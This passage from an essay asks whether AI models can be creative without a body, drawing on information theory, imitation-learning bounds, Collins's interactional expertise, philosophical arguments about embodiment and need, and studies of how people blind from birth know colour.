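Information theory sets a strict limit on what anyone can learn from records. Let W stand for what a maker knew or felt while working, R for all the records, and M for a model trained on them. If nothing about W reaches M except through R, then

I(W; M) ≤ I(W; R)

I(W; M) is the mutual information between W and M, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The data processing inequality holds for every method of training.

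Suppose a baker can tell by touch whether dough needs more kneading and whether it is too wet, and that the four combinations are equally common. Telling them apart takes two bits. If the baker's notes record only "kneaded more" or "stopped", they carry one bit about the dough, and a model trained on them can learn at most that one bit from them. From the note "stopped", the model can only guess whether the dough was too wet, and it will be wrong half the time. If an assistant also noted whether each dough was too wet, the two sets of notes together would carry both bits. R includes every record, so the limit is looser than one person's notes would suggest.

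However, the model may not need the missing information. If wetness never affected what the baker wrote, the model can produce notes exactly like the baker's without any information about wetness. If wetness did affect the notes, perhaps because the baker also recorded a longer rest for wet doughs, they carry some information about it. Given unlimited records, a learner does not need any information it cannot recover from them in order to imitate them.

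That is a strong argument that records are enough, but real records are limited, and a difference that shows in one note out of a million may be too rare to learn from. A creative skill also requires more than imitating old records. If the bakery switches to rye, the baker can feel the new dough and write new notes, but the model has only the old notes, which may leave out the information needed to write the new ones. The inequality stops applying once the model gets information from another source, such as a user's report that the loaf spread across the tray.

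### When one mistake leads to another

A learner can have the right information and still go wrong over a long task. Theorists have worked out how large these errors can get in imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states the basic result and credits it to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell.

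The learner studies the expert's traces until it departs from the expert's choice in only a fraction ε of cases. The cases are situations that the expert got into. The learner then performs the task alone for T steps, each of which can cost between 0 and 1. Its expected total cost, J(learner), obeys

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 and 100 steps, T²ε is 100² × 0.01 = 100. If the expert makes no mistakes, the bound therefore allows the learner to make one at every step.

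For example, suppose an apprentice always forgets the yeast in the first step of a 100-step recipe. If given the master's dough at each step, the apprentice would do the other 99 perfectly, so the error rate is 0.01. But when working alone, the apprentice carries out those 99 steps on a loaf that will not rise. The apprentice has never seen the master rescue such a dough, because the master never leaves out the yeast.

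The damage is smaller if the errors are scattered and can cancel out. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which the expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

which comes to about 29 for the same error rate and length. The formula fits a dancer who has to alternate feet and slips once in a hundred steps on average. A slip puts every later step on the wrong foot, until another slip puts things right.

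Now suppose that the expert corrects the learner during its own practice. In Ross and colleagues' method, called DAgger, the learner acts, the expert says what they would have done in each situation that came up, and the learner trains again with those answers added. They used it to steer a car in a racing game and to play *Super Mario Bros*. If the learner reaches an error rate of ε in situations that its own actions lead to, then

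J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the learner makes at most one extra mistake on average, compared with a possible 100.

This requires an expert who can say what to do in the situations the learner gets into, and a learner that can reduce its error rate to 0.01 in those situations. Mistakes must also be repairable. A master standing by can knead in the forgotten yeast, so u is small. But if an apprentice sculptor knocks the nose off a marble head, even the master can't put it back, so u can be as large as T, and the bound is 100 again.

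A language model's basic training resembles learning a skill from its recorded products. During training, the model predicts each next word in text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue from its own text. If it carelessly puts a baker's arm in a sling at the start of a scene, it must continue from there, and few of its training texts will describe how a baker kneads with one arm in a sling.

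Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the prospects for learning from traces alone are better than the T² bound suggests. They asked how many complete demonstrations a learner needs if it minimises the logarithmic loss, the same penalty that language models minimise in training. Suppose that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps. Then, up to a constant factor, the learner falls short of the expert by at most

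H × log|Π| / n

where H is the length of the task, n the number of demonstrations, and |Π| the number of strategies among which the learner chooses. Doubling the length therefore doubles the number of demonstrations needed, where the older analysis would have quadrupled it. Correction during practice cannot improve on this without further assumptions. In experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, in which they kept the total reward on the same scale, longer tasks did not make the learner worse. Simple experiments with language generation gave broadly similar, though less clear-cut, results.

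Writers don't fit these assumptions well. The main results require the expert's strategy to be among those the learner could adopt, given what the learner observes. A person who describes dough from memory of handling it draws on something that isn't on the page. Writers also don't produce the same next sentence every time. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues prove that dependence on the square of the length is unavoidable in general when penalties can build up at every step, although a condition much like repairability reduces it.

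Writers can often repair a mistake in prose by explaining it in a later sentence. But published books are a poor place to learn how to do this, because authors and editors have removed most of the mistakes. Live jazz recordings keep more of them. Today's chatbots also get some correction on their own work, since raters in post-training often judge text that the model wrote. Robots that learn by acting get more correction, as do systems that train by trial and error against an automatic checker.

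### How far talk can take someone

Collins has spent decades trying to find out how much of a practice people can learn without taking part in it, a question that can't be answered from theory. His interest began partly with Hubert Dreyfus's claim that a computer would need a body to be intelligent. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat answered with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who had been blind and severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins sided with Lenat on this point.

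Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that a community's language grows out of what its members do, so nobody would talk about chairs if people never sat down. But one person can learn the language from the others without doing what they do. Wittgenstein wrote that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Collins thinks this is because the lion lives among other lions, and that a cub with the potential for speech could learn to talk about chairs by growing up among people, even though its legs bend the wrong way for sitting on one.

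Collins and Evans call the result interactional expertise. Someone who has it can discuss a field fluently and make sound technical judgements, but cannot do the work. Collins acquired it in gravitational-wave physics after years among the scientists. In 2000 he argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect these waves with lasers. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length of the 4-kilometre machine would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, who had never built a detector, asked whether the prototype had been running with "power recycling", an arrangement the larger machine would need. It had not, and Barish conceded that new noise could appear, though he called it technical rather than fundamental.

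To test for this expertise, Collins and his colleagues used the imitation game on which Alan Turing based his test. In the basic version, a judge questions two hidden people, one who has the expertise and one who is pretending, and tries to tell which is which. Collins reports that, for the physics game, a physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist answered. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist. The rules banned mathematical and personal questions, and the organisers edited out obvious signs of style.

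Colour-blind people hear others talk about red and green all their lives, while people with ordinary colour vision rarely hear the colour-blind discuss how things look. Collins therefore expected colour-blind people to be better at passing as colour-perceivers in the games than colour-perceivers would be at passing as colour-blind. According to Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), people who talked about colour with colour-blind players could not tell them from colour-perceivers. By contrast, few people have perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Those who lack it have heard little about how it feels, and should do badly when they pretend to have it.

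Collins implies that both games came out as predicted, but gives figures only for a third game, between blind and sighted people. Blind people passed as sighted 86% of the time, while sighted people passed as blind 13% of the time. Only a few people took part, but the gap is large. Sighted people can sample blindness by shutting their eyes, but that helped them less than listening to sighted people had helped the blind.

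### The rejoinder about the body

Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, replied that Collins misunderstands embodiment. The argument continued in a four-part exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007). Evan Selinger argued that people need a body to acquire language, and challenged Collins to show how something without one could become fluent in any language. Madeleine could not see or walk, but she still had a sense of front and back. Collins granted that he had shown less than he thought about the body's irrelevance, but maintained that the body Selinger had in mind was only a "vestigial thing". Hubert Dreyfus thought both had a point, but that Collins still overlooked the need for bodily engagement in full understanding.

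Collins (2020), in *Interactional Imogen*, made further concessions. He argued that immersion in human talk is not enough to learn a language, since cats and dogs live surrounded by it and never learn. Madeleine had a human brain, which had evolved along with human bodies, and computers do not start with that advantage. In terms of the data processing inequality, her evolved brain was a source of information besides the talk around her. Collins added that a computer might also need some basic senses, such as a sense of up and down, but he thought nobody had yet shown this.

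In 2016 Collins still called fluent speech by real computers "a distant dream", but language models are now fluent without a body or an evolved brain. This meets Selinger's challenge as far as fluency goes, but it does not answer Dreyfus, who was asking for full understanding. It also poses a difficulty for Collins, who had argued that computers could not be intelligent because they could not join a community. He holds that reading alone does not give interactional expertise, since someone who knows a field only from its journals cannot tell which papers the specialists ignore. A model has also been trained on specialists' forum arguments and interviews, so it has more information than such a reader, but it lacks whatever specialists say only in unrecorded conversation.

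### Whether fiction is talking or doing

Collins and Evans insist that conversation can teach people to understand a practice such as cycling, pottery or piano playing, but not to do it. Fiction is harder to place because the practice itself consists of using words. A novelist who writes about a bakery needs only interactional expertise in baking, and Collins says his view allows for "an authentic novelist" who has not shared the characters' way of life. But the novelist has to be a practitioner of writing, since many people who can talk brilliantly about novels cannot write one.

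A language model's knowledge of baking is second-hand, as a novelist's may be. But the model learns to write from written examples, and does not have to turn words into movements. It mostly lacks a record of the work between drafts. Casacuberta and Guersenzvaig describe writing as a back and forth between the text and the author's aims, in which the author rereads and makes changes. A finished chapter contains the sentences the author kept, but not the ones that sounded wrong or the reasons for cutting them. A model can reread and revise too, but it has had far fewer examples of revision to learn from.

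Writing fiction also requires things that the imitation games did not. Collins answered questions that a physicist had chosen, and nobody judged his style. A novelist has to decide what to tell without anyone asking, and readers care a great deal about style and about the kind of personal detail that was banned in the physics game.

Collins suggests that soldiers may be unwilling to describe the worst of war to people who were not there, so an outsider could not learn about it from conversation. Stephen Crane had a similar difficulty with *The Red Badge of Courage* (1895). He was born after the American Civil War and had never seen a battle, and he complained that veterans described what they did but not how they felt. The novel nevertheless struck many readers as the work of a veteran. Crane believed he got his sense of the rage of combat from playing football. A model can learn from Crane's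 novel and the many war stories that followed it, but it has no physical experience, such as playing football, to draw on when the accounts leave something out.

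## Whether creative work needs a living body with something at stake

Football may have given Crane a sense of having something at stake, as well as of running and colliding. Players want to win and don't want to get hurt, while a learner could collect any number of facts about a match from other people's accounts and still have nothing to lose in it. Several philosophers think the body contributes to creative work mainly by making things matter to its owner. If they are right, cameras, a robot arm or better records would not be enough unless the machine also had something at stake.

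### Staying alive

In an interview on Belgian classical radio, the Dutch musician Eric de Jong played a Baroque song and then revealed that an AI system had made it. He called the song generic, a kind of average of all Baroque music, and thought this was good news because it showed that human composers are more generic than they believe. In *Information and Data Will Never Deliver Creativity* (2025), the philosopher and cognitive scientist Hanne De Jaegher retells the broadcast and disagrees with him, partly because of what he had said about his own life. As a small boy, de Jong heard the trumpeter Maurice André play Bach's Badinerie on the radio and tried to write down the names, though he could not yet write. His mother saw that it mattered to him and took him to buy the record that day.

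De Jaegher's argument starts from metabolism. A living body has to keep rebuilding itself from what it takes in, so some things around it are good for it and others are poisonous. It also develops new concerns as it lives. When someone in the Rocky Mountains decides to walk in the forest more often, hiking boots, bear spray and a friend who might come along all become relevant. On De Jaegher's account, creativity arises from concerns like these and from relations with others who have them. De Jaegher argues that because an AI system is not alive, nothing matters to it, and it can only predict and average what people have fed into it.

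The argument assumes that only something that must keep itself alive can have anything matter to it, and that creating requires things to matter to the creator. The forest walks give some reason to doubt the first premise. Nobody needs to take them to survive, and they probably increase the danger from bears. If a concern so far from metabolism can make boots relevant, it isn't obvious why concerns have to begin with metabolism. De Jaegher could answer that only a being that already cares about staying alive can take on further concerns. That may be true of every animal, but it would take another argument to show that it is also true of things that aren't animals.

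The second premise faces the objection that a work's value may not depend on what its maker needed. Parents have presumably kept singing the lullabies that helped their babies sleep, so a model trained on lullabies could learn what works without ever having been tired. De Jaegher's example is a mother singing to her baby, where mistakes don't matter because the two are working on their connection. This is convincing, but the value is in the singing, and the song could be a poor one. The example shows that a machine can't take the mother's place, but not that it couldn't write a good song for her. De Jaegher also grants that people can find meaning in their interactions with AI.

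### A gourd too big to use

In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (2026), Davide Andrea Zappulli connects creativity to the body through perception. Zappulli draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Daoist text that took shape in China before 221 BCE. In one of its stories, a king gives Huizi a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. People usually made gourds into water containers and ladles, so Huizi tries both. The container is too heavy to lift and the ladle is too big to dip into anything, so he destroys the gourd. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't use it to float on the rivers and lakes.

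According to Zappulli, Huizi tried the ways of seeing gourds that his culture had taught him and got stuck when none of them worked. The world has its own structure, but people can represent it in different ways, much as one inkblot can look like a bat or like two dancers. Creativity, on this account, means finding a new way of seeing, which requires a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it. Zappulli contrasts this with Boden's view that people create by combining ideas they already have, and describes language models as doing the same with tokens.

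A critic can accept that the world can be represented in more than one way. So can a set of training data, as Hubert Dreyfus pointed out about neural networks, so a model also has to settle on some way of dividing things up. The critic can still dispute the premise that only a living body can find a new way, and the gourd story gives that premise little support. Huizi handled the gourd, struggled to lift it, and still could not see a use for it. Zhuangzi had only Huizi's description, since the gourd no longer existed by then. Zappulli could reply that Zhuangzi had a lifetime's experience of water and of things that float. It is also hard to tell whether Zhuangzi saw the gourd in a new way or combined two old ideas, gourd and boat, as someone once combined a horse and wings.

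This version does predict that a system without a body, given an object for which the familiar uses fail, should list those uses and then get stuck, as Huizi did. The gourd would be a bad test for a language model, because the story is more than two thousand years old and has many translations. An experimenter would need objects that nobody has written about, such as a felt thimble the size of a bucket, and would have to check whether the proposed uses worked. If models did as well as people on many such objects, Zappulli could still say that they had found new uses without seeing anything in a new way, but the theory would then no longer predict which ideas a machine can have.

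### What Vienna needed to hear

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), the Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly discusses Arnold Schoenberg, who conducted a 1913 concert in Vienna that ended in a riot. Kelly grants that a program able to change its own rules of composition could easily produce music as unfamiliar as Schoenberg's was. But he thinks Schoenberg was a great innovator because people could hear in the music a vision of what the world should be, in this case a spare and efficient modernity. Schoenberg need not have known he was responding to what his society needed, as long as listeners could interpret the work that way. Kelly thinks they can't do so if they know the work came from an algorithm. Similarly, he argues, a monkey that happened to type out *Othello* would not be a great playwright.

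Kelly says little about bodies as such, but thinks that only another human being can properly count as a creative artist. The argument has three premises. First, the most radical creativity changes the standards by which people judge a kind of work. Second, such a change is creative only if people can take it as expressing a vision of what is good for them. Third, nobody can take an algorithm's output that way. Kelly's comparison with a monkey at a typewriter gives little support to the third premise, because the monkey types at random. A model learns from what people have written about their lives, so if its music answered a widespread longing, this need not be an accident. Kelly could still reply that nobody had intended the music to do so.

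If a composer and a program independently wrote the same score, note for note, only the composer's could be a creative achievement of this kind on Kelly's account, so no study of the notes could support or refute the claim. Kelly does predict that machines will not change people's standards for judging music, but that prediction is about audiences and depends partly on what they know. In *Art-ificial Intelligence?*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) describes taking a listening test that mixed human and AI Baroque pieces, and then thinking about some painted moonlit landscapes. On learning that no human had made them, Koenfucius would hardly find them ugly but would no longer be moved by them, even though the paintings themselves would be unchanged. Plenty of people probably feel the same, which supports Kelly's view of audiences.

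Kelly concedes more where success can be measured objectively. A strategy in the board game Go is good if it wins, so experts can learn from programs that openings they had dismissed are sound. Kelly also allows that a machine that solved an important open problem might count as a creative mathematician, though not one like Emmy Noether, who changed how mathematicians reason. Language models have since solved such problems, including the one posed by Erdős, so in mathematics Kelly's position now depends on the difference between solving a problem and changing how mathematicians reason.

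The person who prompts the model and chooses among its outputs might also supply the vision, and Kelly partly agrees. The singer Taryn Southern released an album on which algorithms generated the melodies, chords and percussion. Southern wrote the lyrics and adjusted the algorithm until she got the results she wanted. Kelly considers an algorithm used this way to be an instrument, like a trumpet.

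Information theory limits how much someone can contribute by choosing. Picking one of N candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the chooser's preferences, so picking one of 1,024 tunes conveys at most 10 bits. Schoenberg's twelve-tone method begins by ordering the twelve notes of the scale. There are 12! = 479,001,600 possible orders, so specifying one takes up to 28.8 bits, before the composer has written any rhythms or harmonies. Three rounds of choosing among 1,024 variants could convey up to 30 bits.

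But bits count alternatives and don't measure how much a choice matters. Someone who rejects 1,023 tunes and keeps the one that suits a friend's funeral has made the most important choice. This reply to Kelly is much weaker when someone types one line and accepts the first result.

### Creating without curiosity

In *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* (2023), Lindsay Brainard looks to the maker's motives to explain what systems such as ChatGPT lack. Brainard compares two carpenters who build dollhouses. One follows an ornate plan from a library book. The other starts with only a vague idea, tries things out and adjusts them to her taste. Both dollhouses are beautiful and interesting, but only the second carpenter has been creative. Berys Gaut explains such cases with the principle that nobody who is being creative knows in advance exactly what they will make and how. Brainard infers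 that creative people always gain some knowledge or understanding along the way, and argues that curiosity, the desire to gain it, is part of what motivates them.

Brainard also requires a kind of agency in which a work reveals what its maker stands for. Brainard asked ChatGPT for a sonnet in praise of cheese. The sonnet is funny and praises the right things, but nobody would conclude that ChatGPT loves cheese. Brainard supports this with a case from the philosopher Susan Wolf, who imagines that El Greco had astigmatism and could not see the elongation that makes his portraits haunting. He would still have painted them intentionally, but Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge him by what other people see in them. ChatGPT can't taste cheese, so Brainard thinks praising it for the sonnet would be a similar mistake. A model may have inherited preferences from the people who wrote its training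 data and rated its answers, but in Brainard's view these preferences "do not matter to the model".

Some of the supporting evidence is out of date. Brainard relied partly on a report that GPT-4 had no inner dialogue for working through a problem and criticising its own attempts, but current models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Brainard also quotes ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences, but developers train chatbots in how to describe themselves, so this is poor evidence either way. Working to order doesn't rule out curiosity either. Bach wrote many of his cantatas because his job in Leipzig required a steady supply.

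Brainard takes a more useful test for curiosity from the philosopher Lani Watson. In general, people aren't curious about something if they turn down free information about it. A program could pass this test, because engineers can reward it for seeking out whatever it can't yet predict. Brainard would presumably say that the information still didn't matter to the program. But then behaviour can no longer reveal curiosity, and the argument depends on an idea much like De Jaegher's, that nothing can matter to such a system.

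Curiosity may not be necessary for creativity. *The Zhuangzi, creativity, and epistemic virtue* describes a conception of creativity that avoids fixed goals, including the goal of gaining knowledge. Someone who creates this way, perhaps by doodling during a phone call, isn't trying to learn anything.

Brainard's version predicts no particular difference between works by people and works by AI. Brainard accepts that AI products can be thought-provoking, funny and even beautiful, and does not rule out that some future artificial mind could be creative. But Brainard thinks current models can't offer people the exchange that the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro described in his Nobel lecture, in which one person tells another how life feels and asks whether it feels the same to them. That is a good reason to want books by people, although a reader who wrongly believed a person had written a story could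 feel understood in the same way.

The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Original Creativity, Associative Creativity, and AI* settles the matter more directly, by definition. It reserves "original creativity" for makers who have felt experience and make intentional decisions, though it concedes that audiences may not fully recognise such creativity in others. On this definition, no model that lacks experience can have original creativity, however good its work is. People may care whether the author of a poem about grief ever grieved, but the definition doesn't establish whether a machine could write the poem.

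### Engineering a substitute for need

In *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) think that engineers could build part of what is missing. They distinguish external embodiment, meaning interactions with the world, from internal embodiment, which in animals includes monitoring and regulating states such as temperature and blood sugar. AI researchers have mostly worked on the external kind. Kadambi and colleagues cite models' trouble recognising a human figure from a few dots as one sign that they lack embodiment, but the case for the internal kind rests mainly on what it does for people. Signals from the body, for instance, help determine which memories feel good or bad and how people recall them.

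Kadambi and colleagues also argue that data from the body differ in kind from other data, because staying alive depends on keeping certain quantities within narrow ranges. They draw on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its own input and tries to reduce its errors. An error counts for more when the prediction is precise, and precision is one divided by the variance. Suppose that body temperature has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees and room temperature one of 5 degrees. A reading two degrees above the prediction then gives a weighted error of

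- body: 2² / 0.5² = 16
- room: 2² / 5² = 0.16

A two-degree change in temperature counts a hundred times as much in the body as in a room. Next-word prediction has no such built-in priority. The penalty for giving the true word a probability of 0.1 is the same whether the sentence is about a child's fever or a warm kitchen.

As a substitute, Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models internal variables, such as energy and thermal stress, that change over time and alter the system's rewards. A simple version might give a program an energy level with a target of 50, and a reward equal to the number of points it moves closer to that target. A loaf of bread adds 20 points of energy. At an energy of 10, eating the loaf reduces the distance from the target from 40 to 20, for a reward of 20. At an energy of 50, eating it increases the distance from 0 to 20, for a reward of −20. The loaf's value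 depends on the program's current energy, which at least resembles what De Jaegher means by relevance.

Researchers have already built simpler agents, without language models, that regulate themselves in similar ways. In work that Kadambi and colleagues describe, such agents helped each other only when their internal states were coupled, so that one agent's shortage affected the other. According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’*, the variables could track things like uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and would not have to copy biology. These would be useful to a system that tends to overstate what it knows, but they are very different from bodily needs such as hunger.

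De Jaegher would probably not accept any of these variables as a need. When the energy level reaches zero, nothing happens to the program unless a programmer has arranged it. Even a program that is deleted at zero does not build itself from the bread, as a living body builds itself from food. The variables might also fail to answer Kadambi and colleagues' objection that models process the word "hunger" without ever having known need, since a variable might regulate behaviour without feeling like anything. Whether these differences affect creative work depends on what need contributes to it. If hunger helps a writer mainly by making bread stand out in a crowded kitchen, a variable that directs attention to bread might help in the same way.

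A prompt might also be enough for a single scene. Kadambi and colleagues point out that a model can write consistently in the style of a Victorian poet without estimating any internal state of its own, and it can presumably write as a hungry baker in the same way. A persistent variable might help more in a novel, where a character who missed breakfast in chapter seven should still be short-tempered in chapter eight, but a line in the author's notes might do the same.

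### Is the output generic because nothing is at stake?

De Jaegher's claim that AI output is averaged and generic is the part of her argument that people can check against the works. The output isn't literally averaged. If half the songs in a collection run at 60 beats per minute and half at 180, their average is 120, a tempo that none of them has. A model that had learned to predict the tempo would give 60 and 180 a probability of one half each and pick one of them. The output could still be generic if a model keeps to the most common choices. Researchers have looked for differences of this kind between stories by models and stories by people.

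If a model's output is generic, its lack of needs is only one possible cause. In *A New Kind Of Creative Poverty*, Afra Wang (2026) compares the training of language models to the rewards and punishments of the Simplified Chinese internet. Raters who prefer safe answers could make a model dull in a similar way. A researcher can test this by comparing stories from the same model before and after post-training. The model has no living body or needs at either stage, so if its stories become more alike, the cause must be the training.

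Comparing a thousand stories by one model with a thousand stories by different novelists also needs care, because each novelist has lived a different life and the model's stories all come from the same parameters. One novelist asked for a thousand stories would repeat things too.

To isolate the effect of need, an experimenter could train two copies of an agent on the same text. One copy's energy level would depend on what it did, and the other's would rise and fall at random. Judges would then compare the agents' stories without knowing which agent wrote which. The tests that Kadambi and colleagues propose would measure whether an agent rests or looks for food when this conflicts with its task, and whether it helps another agent in distress, but not the quality of anything it makes.

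If the agent with the working energy level wrote stories that were less generic than the other agent's, De Jaegher would have to explain how a simulated need could substitute for a real one. If the stories were equally generic, she could say that neither agent ever had anything to lose.

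## Evidence from people who lack a sense, and from studies of movement and creativity

Experimenters can't take away a person's needs or senses to see how their skills change, but some people are born without sight, hearing or hands. Comparing them with other people is a natural experiment. Someone blind from birth can't see or feel that flamingos are pink, so they must hear it from other people or work it out. If blind adults know as much about how things look as sighted adults do, language and the remaining senses must carry that information in a usable form. Where blind adults know less, sight supplies something that the other sources lack or make hard to learn.

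### A child who looked with her hands

John Locke thought that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might take yellow to be the flower's texture. *Language and Experience* (1985), an often-cited study by Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman, describes how young blind children learn to talk. For one of them, a girl called Kelli, looking at something meant exploring it with her hands. When an experimenter told her to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back.

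She also knew that other people looked with their eyes. *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) recounts that at four, Kelli understood that physical things have colours and thoughts do not, and that only eyes can detect colours. She had not made the mistake Locke expected, and she knew that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

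Somebody could simply have told Kelli that her dog was golden. The psychologist Marina Bedny and her colleagues asked adults about many animals to find out how blind people learn about appearance more generally.

### Furry elephants and scaly sharks

Kim and colleagues tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, along with 35 sighted people online for comparison. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put them in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean that the groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that their rankings were unrelated.

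They also measured how easily sighted people could put each feature into words, using the labels these participants gave their piles. The measure, Simpson's Diversity Index, is the chance that two words picked at random from all the answers are the same:

D = Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the total number of words and n is the number of times each word appears. If seven people call an animal "white" and three call it "cream", D is (7×6 + 3×2) / (10×9) = 48/90, or about 0.53.

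| Feature | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words (D) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants did worst on colour. On each of the other features, more than 30% of them gave answers that the researchers could not distinguish from sighted people's, but none did on colour. Colour is the easiest feature to describe, so they should have done best on it if they had mainly memorised sighted people's descriptions.

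Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most land mammals have fur, and some of the blind participants said that elephants (30%), rhinos (45%) and hippos (50%) do too. Over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as most fish do, while most sighted participants said that sharks have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so here inference led to the right answer more often than sight did.

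Another possible explanation for the colour result is that people rarely mention animals' typical colours, even though they are easy to describe. Speakers have more reason to mention that a sheep is black than that it is white. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence that people talk less about animals' colours than about their shapes. But Ostarek and Bottini (2021), in *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, cite a later analysis which found that animals' typical colours are surprisingly hard to recover from what sighted people say. If so, the blind participants may have been good at learning from descriptions but had too few descriptions of colour to learn from.

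Touch could also explain part of the pattern. Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, because they have felt other shapes, but could not learn its colour. Kim and colleagues accept that their data can't fully rule out this role for touch. A model trained only on text has no sense of touch, so the high scores for shape are weaker evidence about such models than they appear.

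### Why a polar bear might be black

Colour is a better test of what people can learn from language, because nobody can touch or hear it. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a second study, in which Judy Kim and colleagues asked 20 blind and 19 sighted adults about the colours of 54 kinds of object. Almost all the sighted participants said bananas are yellow, but only half of the blind participants did.

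The two groups gave much more similar answers to questions about how colour works. Both expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to match in colour, and thought two books were less likely to. They made the same distinctions for objects they could not have learned about from anyone, such as a green gem that people on an imaginary island used for power. When the researchers asked why objects such as stop signs have the colours they do, about half of each group cited convention and a quarter cited the need to be visible.

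In an example quoted in Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, sighted participants said that polar bears' white fur hides them in snow, while some blind participants said that polar bears are black to absorb heat. The blind participants' reasoning is sensible, and polar bears do have black skin under their fur, but the colour they gave is wrong. A novelist who reasoned this way could write a coherent scene about a black polar bear on the ice, and sighted readers would notice the mistake at once.

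In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues looked for the same kind of reasoning about manufactured things. They asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Each participant's estimates were compared with those of a sighted reference group, and the average correlation was 0.59 for blind participants and 0.72 for sighted participants. Other people had rated how much having many colours helps each object do its job. These ratings predicted the two groups' estimates about equally well, with correlations of 0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people. One sighted participant explained an answer about fairy tale books by mentioning the ones at home. A blind participant said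 that such books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention.

These participants understood colour in the sense that they drew the right inferences about it, even for things they had never encountered. This counts against Locke and against the claim that nobody can think about a sensory quality without having sensed it. But answering a question about colour is easier than thinking of colour unprompted, as a writer must. Kim and colleagues mention earlier research in which blind people gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how similar objects were, even when they knew the colours.

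Language also conveys some of the looser associations that writers use. Sighted people tend to think red is heavier than yellow. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that people blind from an early age think so too, though less strongly (*Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*).

### Two forms of colour knowledge in the brain

Blind people might still understand colour through their other senses. Locke described a blind man who said that scarlet was like the sound of a trumpet. If blind people understand each colour through some sound or texture, their knowledge of colour still depends on sensation.

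Brain scans offer a partial test. *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020) compared brain activity in blind and sighted people as they thought about the colours of familiar fruit and vegetables. A region probably represents colour if its activity patterns are more alike for items of similar colour, such as strawberries and tomatoes, than for items of different colours, such as strawberries and lemons. A region of the visual cortex showed this similarity only in sighted people, while part of the left anterior temporal lobe, towards the front of the brain, showed it in both groups.

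The neuroscientist Yanchao Bi, who worked on that study, infers that people have two forms of knowledge about such things, one derived from the senses and one from language and reasoning, and develops this into a theory in *Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain* (2021). The blind participants' knowledge of colour showed up in a region associated with language and abstract thought, which counts against the idea that blind people generally understand colour through their other senses, for example by likening scarlet to the sound of a trumpet. However, Ostarek and Bottini point out that scans of this kind can miss differences between individuals. If one person linked scarlet to a trumpet and another to hot metal, an analysis of the whole group might find neither link.

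Sighted people seem to need the two forms to work together. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, studied 33 people whose strokes had mostly spared the visual regions concerned. Participants saw grey pictures of fruit and vegetables and judged whether each was normally red. The more damage a patient had to the fibres linking the visual colour region with the language region at the front of the temporal lobe, the more weakly the visual region represented the colours. Patients with more damage to these fibres also did worse on tests of what colour things are, including one without words. The link with damage remained after the researchers accounted for the total size of the injury.

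So people who have seen thousands of bananas can apparently still lose their knowledge of what colour bananas are if their visual system loses contact with language. This is a problem for the view that words are a thin layer on top of sensory knowledge. It doesn't prove that words can replace that knowledge, because the patients had lost the connection between vision and language but kept their visual experience.

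### A painter who has never seen

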